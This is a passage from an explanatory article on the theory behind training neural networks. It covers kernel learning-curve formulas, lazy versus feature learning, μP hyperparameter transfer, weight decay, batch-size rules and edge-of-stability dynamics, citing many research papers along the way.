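The same theory can show that a design is hopeless. In the parity problem, each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1, and the task is to say whether the number of +1s is odd or even. Simon, Dickens and colleagues considered kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, which include the tangent kernel of any fully connected network. They showed that when d is odd, these kernels need at least 2ᵈ⁻² examples to reduce the error to a quarter of the variance. When d is 21, that is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

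The error formula is not fully proved, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with random Gaussian ones that have the same statistics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested it on synthetic problems and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its predictions agreed well with the results of both kernel regression and real networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment, the formula still worked reasonably well for networks only 20 units wide.

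### Starting from the raw data

To use this recipe on images, a builder needs the eigenvalues and modes. Builders usually find them by computing the kernel for every pair of images in a large sample and then decomposing the resulting matrix numerically. For 50,000 images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. This is less work than training a large network, but it saves little compared with running the kernel regression itself.

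*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaced this step with a formula. The method measures how much the data vary in each direction and how the target breaks down into polynomials. The modes are approximately the Hermite polynomials, a standard family. Each eigenvalue is a coefficient set by the kernel, multiplied by the variances of the directions that the polynomial uses.

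For example, suppose the data vary in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.05, and the kernel is a Gaussian with a squared width of 10. Up to a common factor, a straight-line trend in the first direction has an eigenvalue of 1/10 = 0.1, and a quadratic trend in that direction has (1/10)² = 0.01. A straight-line trend in the second direction has 0.05/10 = 0.005. The kernel will therefore need fewer examples to learn the quadratic trend in the first direction than the straight-line trend in the second.

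Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, then tested it on image datasets. It predicted how test error falls with the amount of data on CIFAR-5m (a larger, synthetic relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, it also predicted how many examples kernel regression needs to reach an error of 0.5. The formula predicted actual values, whereas much of the earlier theory gave only the rate at which error falls.

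The method needs a sample of labelled examples as well as the raw inputs to break down a real target, so the title slightly oversells it. The kernel must also be wide compared with the spread of the data, some kernels need data that vary in many directions, and the data must be "Gaussian enough". The predictions are worse on simpler datasets because these look less Gaussian. They deteriorate from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and are worse still on ordinary tabular data.

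### Lazy training and feature learning

If a network's kernel stays fixed during training, the network keeps the features it started with, and training only changes how it combines them. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behavior lazy training. They showed that multiplying a model's output by a large number also causes it, provided that the output starts near zero, so width is not its real cause. If the output is 100 times as sensitive to the parameters, the parameters need to move only about a hundredth as far.

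To see the difference, Chizat and colleagues generated data with a small "teacher" network of three hidden units and trained a "student" network of 20 units to imitate it. When the student's parameters started small, its units turned during training until they pointed in the teacher's three directions. When the parameters started large, the units barely moved. Both students fitted the 15 training points almost perfectly, but the lazy one, with large starting parameters, did so without learning the three features that produced the data. In a larger version, with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, test error rose as the starting parameters grew.

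In the learning mechanics paper, Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under load. A small force stretches the material in proportion to the force without changing its internal structure, while a large force rearranges that structure. Just as the beam formula fails once the steel yields, the kernel formula fails once the features change.

Practical networks seem to be well past that point. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 89.7% of test images right with a standard VGG-11 network and 91.0% with a standard ResNet. Lazy versions of the same networks scored 61.7% and 56.7%. These differences overstate how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features, because the lazy networks trained badly and got only 55 to 61% of the training images right. A method using fixed random features scored 84.2%, so the gain from feature learning may be closer to 7 percentage points than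 to 30.

A small gap in accuracy can mean a large difference in the data required. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks to tell dogs from horses and compared them with their tangent kernels. According to the fitted curves, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and about 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. A builder who relied on the kernel formula would overestimate the data needed, and by more as the target error fell.

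Vyas and colleagues also found that widening a network, with the number of examples fixed, first lowered its error and then raised it toward the kernel's. This need not contradict the Discretization Hypothesis, under which a finite network takes less compute than an infinite one and typically performs worse, because there is more than one kind of infinite network. If the output is divided by N instead of √N, then in the earlier calculation each unit must move by about its own size to change the output by 1, however many units there are. An infinitely wide network of this kind does learn features, and this limit is the basis of the rules for carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one.

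Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, showed that infinitely wide networks that learn features are also kernel machines, but with kernels that depend on the training data. These kernels gave a lower test loss on benchmark datasets than the fixed kernels of lazy networks. Because they can't be worked out from the architecture alone, theorists must solve for them numerically before calculating the test error.

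The lazy theory still has some uses for real networks. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning networks on one polynomial at a time and found that the kernel's eigenvalues predicted how long each took to learn. The time scaled as one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) is close to lazy. That seems plausible, since fine-tuning starts from features that are already good.

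### Solvable models that learn features

The three-step recipe calculates test error for kernels, but no general theory yet does so for feature-learning networks. Theorists have instead solved particular cases, mostly with a teacher network and artificial Gaussian inputs.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) solves two of these. In the simpler network, each input passes through its own pair of parameters, a and w, and training uses weight decay, a penalty on a² + w² that keeps the parameters small. For a given product aw, the smallest possible penalty is 2|aw|, reached when a and w are equal in size. Training the network is therefore the same as fitting a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, a method called the LASSO. The LASSO sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, which is a simple form of choosing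 features. The other network squares the signals in its hidden layer, and training it corresponds to a similar problem about matrices.

Because signal-processing researchers had already studied both problems, Defilippis and colleagues could calculate how the error depends on the amount of data and the weight decay. With too little weight decay, the error first falls as data are added, then rises as the network starts to fit noise. With the right amount, the error falls as fast as it could with any method. Defilippis and colleagues used the equations beyond the range where they are proved, but the results closely matched simulations. The calculation describes only the best-fitting network, not how gradient descent finds it.

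*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) supplies that missing part for wide networks that square their signals, by following gradient descent step by step. Defilippis and colleagues point out that it assumes noiseless outputs and no weight decay. Its results cover only squaring. However, in a simulation with ReLU, a much more common operation that replaces negative signals with zero, the loss fell at nearly the predicted rate after an initial drop.

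*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) solves a simplified version of attention, the operation language models rely on to let each token draw on earlier ones. The model receives a series of worked examples in its input and must infer the rule behind them without changing its parameters. If the inputs have the same correlations in every series, and the series are long, a deep network has no advantage over a shallow one. If the correlations vary from series to series, the model learns to carry out something like gradient descent within its layers, and too little depth or width can limit its performance. The rules and the attention are both linear. The theory also assumes that the model uses fresh data at every training step, so it doesn't cover what happens when data run out.

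The solvable case that comes closest to a builder's question is in Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. They asked how wide a student network should be for a given amount of data. Their teacher has many hidden units, each of which contributes one feature to the output with its own weight v. They calculated what an ideal learner could recover, and found that each feature stays completely hidden until the data reach a threshold and then becomes partly visible in a single jump. The condition for feature i is

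$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon} > \lambda_\sigma$$

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, Δ the variance of the noise and ε the learner's current error. The threshold on the right depends only on the nonlinear operation in the hidden layer. A feature with half the weight would need four times as much data if ε stayed the same, but it needs somewhat less because learning the stronger features has already reduced ε.

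The number of features above the threshold, called the effective width, turned out to be a good guide to how wide a student should be in ordinary training. With 200 inputs, a teacher of 100 units and 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student's spare units fitted noise. Students near the effective width did almost as well as the ideal learner.

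The derivation is not rigorous, and it excludes some nonlinear operations, including ReLU. The simulations of the ideal learner began with the teacher's parameters for the recoverable features, so they confirm the equations but don't show that a learner could find those features from scratch. A builder would also need to know the weights v in advance. Nguyen and Barbier assume that the weights fall off as a power law, partly because word frequencies and the fine detail in photographs do, but they acknowledge that neither pattern measures how much a feature matters to a task.

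## Choosing training settings on a small model

A builder who can't calculate a network's test error still has to choose its learning rate and the spread of its random initial parameter values. The usual method is to try several values and keep the best, but nobody can do that with a model too expensive to train twice. The builder can run the trials on a small model instead, if they know how the best values change with size. Durand could apply a wind-tunnel result to a full-size propeller because he knew to keep V/ND the same. Theorists have found a comparable rule for a network's width, and less settled rules for depth and batch size.

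Copying a small model's settings unchanged to a larger one doesn't work. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the narrowest network's best rate.

### Why wider layers need smaller steps

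A hidden unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter, called a weight, and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is only about √n times the size of a single term. If each input is about 1 in size and each weight about 1/√n, the sum is about √n × 1/√n = 1 in size at any width.

To raise a unit's output on an example, a training step raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers those on negative inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. One step therefore changes the output of a unit with n inputs by about nη.

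With a learning rate of 0.002, a unit's output changes by about 0.5 at width 256, which is large but tolerable for an output of about 1. At width 8,192, it changes by about 16, which is far larger than the original output. To keep the change the same, the learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the width. The larger network is 32 times as wide, so its hidden layers need a rate of 0.002/32, or 0.0000625.

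Dividing every learning rate by 32 would be a mistake, though, because it would leave the wide model's embedding almost untrained. The embedding is the first layer of a language model, and it looks up a list of numbers for each token. It doesn't add anything up across the width, so a step changes each number by about η whether the model is narrow or wide.

The output layer does add up n terms, so it needs the smaller learning rate. It also needs smaller starting weights. Training pushes each hidden unit in a direction set by its output weight, so the units' effects on the network's output add up instead of canceling. If the output weights have the usual size of 1/√n, a change of about 1 in every hidden unit changes the output by about n × 1/√n = √n. Weights of size 1/n keep that change at about 1. This amounts to dividing the output by n instead of √n, which lets an infinitely wide network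 learn features.

Yang and Hu named the full set of rules maximal update parameterization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without any signal growing with the width. In this table, n is the width, and a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum.

| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate with Adam | Learning rate with plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
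| Input or embedding, and biases | Constant | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Hidden | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | Constant |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

Common software instead uses a variance of 1/n for the output layer and a single learning rate for everything. For transformers, μP also changes attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them pair by pair and adding up the products. The standard design divides this sum by √d, which suits uncorrelated lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so μP divides by d.

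Suppose trials at width 256 show that 0.002 is the best rate for Adam. The transfer to width 8,192 then looks like this:

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Hidden and output learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0000625 |
| Standard deviation of hidden weights at the start | 0.0625 | 0.0110 |
| Standard deviation of output weights at the start | 0.0625 | 0.00195 |

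The number of hidden weights grows with the square of the width, so each token takes roughly 1,000 times as much compute in the wide model. A builder could run hundreds of trials on the narrow model with less compute than a single full-size run.

### Tests on larger models

Yang and colleagues tuned small proxy models and applied the settings to larger ones through μP, without tuning the larger ones at all.

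| Target | Proxy | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Same as 5 trials on the target | Median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 from tuning the target directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one full training run | Test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with the standard settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | Test loss of 1.98, against 2.03 with the original settings |

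In the translation and BERT tests, training diverged when the team copied the proxy's settings without μP. The GPT-3 test is the closest to a builder's real problem, because tuning a model of that size directly was not feasible. It is also the least clean comparison, because the team later found that the baseline had mistakenly used a different form of attention, and numerical problems had forced it to train the μP model at higher precision. Some of the improvement from 2.03 to 1.98 may come from those differences. Still, settings found on a model 168 times smaller trained the large one well.

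μP predicts which learning rate will give the lowest loss, but not what that loss will be. It also has limits at the small end. Yang and colleagues found that proxies generally had to be at least about 256 units wide and train for about 5,000 steps. The method does come with a cheap check. Under μP, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one at every point in training, so if the wider model falls behind early on, the builder probably has a bug.

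### Why it works at ordinary widths

The argument for μP is about infinitely wide networks, so it implies only that the best learning rate settles as width grows. A builder needs it to have nearly settled by the width of the proxy. The loss must keep improving beyond that width, or there would be no point in training the larger model. Yang and colleagues left open why the best learning rate settles before the loss does.

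In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how fast the best learning rate has to settle as models get wider for tuning on a small model to save compute. The loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate grows with the square of the error. Suppose that making a model 16 times wider cuts the gap between its loss and an infinitely wide model's to a quarter. If the error in the learning rate also falls to a quarter, the extra loss falls to a sixteenth, and tuning on a small model saves a lot of compute. If the error only halves, the extra loss falls to a quarter, no faster than the loss gap, and tuning on a small model has no lasting advantage over tuning a medium-sized model and using that one.

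μP doesn't rule out the bad case. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on artificial data under μP, and the best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

Learning rates chosen on a small model seem to transfer better for language models. When the team separated the most productive directions of each training step from the rest, those directions accounted for most of the fall in loss and behaved almost identically at every width. The benefit of extra width came from the remaining directions, which have little effect on the best learning rate. This explanation may not carry over to a newer optimizer called Muon, which spread the fall in loss over many more directions. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci et al., 2024) had reported a similar split in the curvature of the loss. Under μP, the largest curvatures,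 which limit the safe step size, followed nearly the same path at every width, while the smaller ones did not.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that, as width grows, the best learning rate converges to a fixed, nonzero value in deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. For the first training step, the gap between the best rate at width n and its limit shrinks as 1/√n, so going from width 256 to 8,192 makes the gap about 5.7 times smaller. For a single training example whose squared inputs average 1, the best first-step rate approaches 1 divided by the number of trained layers, or 0.1 for ten layers. This result predicts a learning rate from first principles, but the proof doesn't cover Adam or nonlinear networks.

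### The dispute over weight decay

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) argues that μP works in practice largely for reasons its derivation leaves out.

Most software applies weight decay by multiplying every weight at each step by 1 − ηλ, which is slightly less than 1, where η is the learning rate and λ is a number the builder chooses. Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the settings that μP does not transfer, but Kosson and colleagues found that in long runs weight decay largely determines whether the learning rate transfers.

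The 1/n rule works only if changes to the weights add up while the weights themselves behave like random numbers. Measurements on language models showed that these conditions hold only briefly. Each batch had about a million tokens, far more than the width of the network, and the changes from different tokens interfere with one another. The weights also stop looking random once they consist mostly of past updates. From then on, a 1% change in the weights changes a layer's output by about 1% at any width, so a wide model should be trained with steps of the same relative size as a narrow one.

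With Adam, the updates grow the weights and the decay shrinks them. These effects eventually balance, and the size of a step relative to the weights becomes proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. In the transfer to width 8,192, η falls by a factor of 32 in the hidden layers. If λ stays at 0.1, the relative steps end up √32, or 5.7, times too small. Raising λ to 3.2 keeps ηλ at 0.0002, so the relative steps match. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues got good transfer when they raised λ in this way and poor transfer when they left it unchanged.

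The higher weight decay therefore eventually cancels μP's reduction in the learning rate. On this account, μP still helps early in training, when it keeps the wide model's relative steps small before they grow to their normal size. This resembles warmup, which builders already use to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. Kosson and colleagues dropped the 1/n rule and got similar transfer from an extra warmup that rose exponentially, though training was slightly less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted half the run.

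Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found that almost all of μP's advantage over a standard model came from not reducing the embedding layer's learning rate as 1/n. Every layer's learning rate fell as 1/n in their standard model, and they tested all 16 combinations of the four remaining differences from μP. Their result is compatible with the weight-decay account because they took the 1/n rule for hidden layers as given, whereas Kosson and colleagues asked whether that rule is needed.

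Neither finding is a reason to stop using μP, and Kosson and colleagues call it perfectly valid when the builder also scales the weight decay. But a builder who relied on the derivation alone would not have found the version that works best.

### Deeper networks

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that it passes to the next layer. In a model with L layers, the total would grow in proportion to √L if the layers' contributions were unrelated, and in proportion to L if they all pointed in the same direction. Researchers have therefore proposed multiplying each contribution by 1/√L or 1/L.

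*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/L and by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and found that only 1/L kept the best learning rate the same from 2 layers to 128. The paper calls the resulting rules CompleteP. Under these rules, going from 2 layers to 128 divides each layer's contribution by 64 and leaves the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged. According to the paper's theory, 1/√L also keeps individual layers close to the lazy regime, which wastes some of the depth. At 1.9 billion parameters, models trained with CompleteP needed 12% less compute than those trained with μP to reach the same loss at the best choice of width and depth, and 34% less for a 179-layer model.

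An earlier paper argued that no such rule could transfer settings across depth, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about this. The rules also depend on the architecture. In the same paper, the learning rate did not transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its internal signals at a fixed length, until the researchers derived new rules for it.

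### Batch size

Training with larger batches gives less noisy gradients and takes fewer steps to get through the same data. Many chips can share the work of one step, so training also finishes sooner.

When the batch size changes, the learning rate should change with it. For plain gradient descent, the usual rule is linear. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so each step should be twice as long. For Adam, theory supports a square-root rule. When noise dominates the gradient, doubling the batch makes the typical gradient √2 times smaller. Adam divides by that size, so each step already moves √2 times as far in the useful direction, and raising the learning rate by a further factor of √2 doubles the progress per step. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured the learning rate scaling as batch size to the power 0.56, close to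 the square root's 0.5. At that exponent, a batch eight times as large calls for a learning rate about 3.2 times as high, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule and 8 under the linear one.

These rules don't tell a builder which batch size to use. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed a simple model of the tradeoff, in which the data D and the number of steps K needed to reach a given loss depend on the batch size B:

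$$D = D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad K = K_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

Suppose the critical batch size, B_crit, is a million tokens. A batch of 100,000 tokens then uses 10% more data than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of steps. A batch of a million uses twice the minimum of both. A batch of 10 million uses 11 times the minimum data and 10% more steps than the minimum.

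The OpenAI team suggested estimating the critical batch size from how much the gradients of individual examples differ, which would take little compute. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo, a family of open language models, in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They briefly continued training saved copies from different stages with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The gradient-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and neither is true of language models.

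Direct measurements showed that the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a builder may be able to measure it on a small model before training a larger one. Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to plan a 1-billion-parameter run that started with a small batch size and doubled it twice. The run took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

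To choose one batch size for a whole training run, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule from earlier work, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens and D is the number of training tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, this gives 3.4 million. The paper subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two, which leaves about 2.1 million.

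A more basic fault of the 2018 model is that it implies the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that this contradicts experience with Adam, where the best batch grows with the amount of data. Schaipp fitted a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, which gives a best batch of about 1.1 million tokens when training on 100 billion. A rule DeepSeek published in 2024 gives 3.2 million. The difference may not matter much, since in the *Hypersphere Optimization* experiments the lowest loss varied by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and a million tokens.

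*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports another departure from the 2018 model. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run. Under such a schedule, small batches needed less data to reach moderate losses, but larger batches needed less to reach lower ones. The team also got a lower loss by raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens than by keeping it at 4 million. However, when comparing batch sizes from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, the team used the same learning rate for all of them. That rate may have been too high for the small batches, which could explain part of their disadvantage at lower losses.

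### Fitted rules and current practice

Builders usually train larger models on more data, but the theory behind μP assumes a fixed training length as width grows. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls longer training a major challenge for the theory. The alternative is to measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a curve.

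In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, a team led by Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula for the best learning rate using models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In the formula, doubling the data lowers the best rate by 22% and doubling the model size lowers it by 14%. The team then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with the fitted rate scored consistently higher on two benchmarks than those trained with settings from μP. This is serious evidence against μP because the runs were long and used a modern architecture, though they tested one team's version of μP, which combined rules from several papers.

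Zhou and colleagues also found that giving the embedding its own learning rate made no noticeable difference, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. A likely reason is that the fitted rate falls much more slowly than 1/n. A thousandfold increase in parameters lowers it less than fivefold, so the embedding never gets a rate that is far too small.

Kosson and colleagues list the 2025 models Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the language models trained with variants of μP. They add that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP was used. The list is probably incomplete, because commercial developers often keep their training details private. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites published tests of μP on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by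 current standards.

Fitting a curve can take a lot of compute, and the result can depend on which runs are included. The runs behind Step Law, a widely cited 2025 rule for learning rate and batch size, took nearly a million GPU hours. When Schaipp refitted Step Law's batch-size rule without the longest run at each model size, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The formula with separate terms for batch size and steps was more stable, recovering almost the same rule from 28% of the runs.

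## Predicting whether training will stay stable

Even with a good rule for the best learning rate, a builder needs to know how much higher the rate could go before training fails. Theorists can answer this exactly for the simplest kind of loss, ½λx², which is a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0. The number λ is the bowl's curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent takes x to

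$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands farther from it each time.

At a learning rate of 0.02, the curvature threshold is 2/0.02 = 100. With a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the error by −0.8, so ten steps shrink it to 11% of its original size. With a curvature of 110, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so after ten steps it is 6.2 times its original size. The one-parameter model described earlier has a curvature of 8, so its learning rate has to stay below 2/8 = 0.25, which is why it converged at 0.1 and diverged at 0.3.

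In a bowl with many parameters, the curvature varies by direction, and the error in each direction shrinks or grows separately. Training is therefore stable only if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is below 2/η.

### Training at the edge of stability

The sharpness of a neural network's loss changes as the parameters move, unlike that of a quadratic bowl. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training usually works without the sharpness staying below 2/η throughout, contrary to the textbook explanation. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the 2/η threshold at 200.

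The sharpness climbed to 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the formula for the bowl predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The loss began falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. The team called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began climbing again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

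For much of a full-batch run, a builder can predict the sharpness from the learning rate without knowing the data or the architecture. Few properties of a network are that easy to predict, but this one is of little use by itself.

Staying below the threshold is rarely practical. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network called VGG with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Based on the starting value, any learning rate up to about 0.3 would seem safe, but staying below the threshold for the whole run would require a rate under 0.0009.

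### How the swings correct themselves

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in *Self-Stabilization* (2022) why training can continue without diverging when the parameters swing back and forth. The loss of a network is like a valley that is narrower in some places than in others. When the parameters swing from wall to wall, the gradient on both walls also points slightly toward the wider part of the valley, so the swings move the parameters to where the curvature, or sharpness, is lower. In a bowl with the same curvature everywhere, the swings would leave the sharpness unchanged.

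Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, the equations are

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right)$$

The first equation is the bowl formula with a curvature of 2/η + y. In the second, α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. Because x is squared, swings in either direction lower the sharpness.

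Suppose that η is 0.02 again, α is 50 and β is 10,000. Each step then adds 1 to the sharpness and subtracts 100x². If the sharpness starts at 100 and x at 0.01, the equations give:

| Step | Sharpness | Size of swing | Extra loss from the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 115 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| 22 | 100 | 0.33 | 5.4 |
| 26 | 73 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

At first the swings are too small to stop the sharpness from rising past the threshold. They then grow until, at a size of 0.1, they lower the sharpness as fast as training raises it. They keep growing and drive the sharpness well below 100, where they die away. Training then raises the sharpness again and the cycle repeats, much like the cycles in predator-prey models. The jump in loss around step 22 is part of the correction, although it looks like a failure.

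The derivation assumes that training raises the sharpness and that there is only one unstable direction. Real networks often have several at once, and their swings interact, sometimes chaotically.

### The averaged path

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by tracking only the centre of the swings. Swings to the left and right cancel on average, but their effect on the sharpness depends on the square of their size, so it doesn't cancel. The average path therefore follows the ordinary gradient plus a steady push toward lower sharpness.

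To find the strength of that push, the team used the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one average squared swing, σ², cancels the rise exactly. With a single unstable direction it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}$$

For the numbers above, σ² is 0.01, so a typical swing is 0.1. The swings add σ²/η, or 0.5, to the average loss. The full version, called a central flow, handles any number of unstable directions.

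The predictions matched real training closely on several architectures, including a transformer for images. The calculated path stayed near the network's actual parameters long after the sharpness reached the threshold, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away. The theory also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the swings in each unstable direction. It worked for RMSProp, a relative of Adam, as well as plain gradient descent. According to the theory, a higher learning rate speeds up training and confines it to flatter regions, so two learning rates can lead to different models.

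The match was worse at high learning rates and after large spikes. Errors also built up more often with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The theory covers only full-batch training. Practical training uses a random sample of the data at each step, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at a fixed value. Running gradient descent also takes less computation than using the central flow to find roughly where the parameters will go.

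The largest gap is that nobody knows why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. In the two-parameter model, if the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness at the solution is a² + b², so it is higher when the parameters have had to grow more. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that sharpness also rises in deep linear networks, but say there is no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Experiments show that the sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Until theorists can calculate α from the data and the architecture, they have to measure it during training and can't say beforehand when a run will reach the edge.

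### Reproducing large failures in small models

Training a large language model can produce loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss like those in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. The loss often recovers, but a bad spike can ruin a run. The edge of stability explains some spikes. Because Adam rescales the gradients, its threshold applies to a rescaled sharpness and is about 38/η at common settings. When the sharpness passes that threshold, either the swings bring it down, with a spike in the loss, or Adam's running average of gradient sizes adjusts and shortens the steps. An average over roughly the last 20 steps (β₂ = 0.95) is more likely to adjust in time to prevent the spike than one over the last 1,000 (β₂ = 0.999).

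*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this explanation, but its experiments were on slower failures, in which the loss gradually diverges. Other teams had seen these failures in models too expensive to train repeatedly. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of the failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

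One of the failures begins in attention, which gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 2 become shares of 27% and 73%. If both scores are ten times as large, the second token gets more than 99.99%. Very large scores therefore make the model attend to a single token, and training breaks down. A score is the product of two lists of numbers, each computed with its own weights, so doubling both sets of weights quadruples the score.

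Without a remedy, larger models failed at lower learning rates. A remedy from large-scale practice, which rescales both lists to a standard size before multiplying them, worked equally well on small models. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the lowest rate in the team's tests. (Scaling the learning rate with width did not make the remedy unnecessary.)

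The team then tried to predict a failure. Every run in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models after 2,000 steps and used it to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model without the remedy and it diverged. Its largest score was close to the predicted one.

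This is a single confirmed forecast, and the figure of 10,000 came from watching other runs fail. But it shows that builders can extrapolate the cause of a failure as well as the loss. This is useful because the loss may look healthy in every smaller model. The same approach also revealed a little-documented problem with Adam, which adds a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. Gradients shrank as models grew, and once a gradient is as small as the constant, Adam's step is about half as long as it should be. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate.

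### Keeping trillion-parameter runs stable

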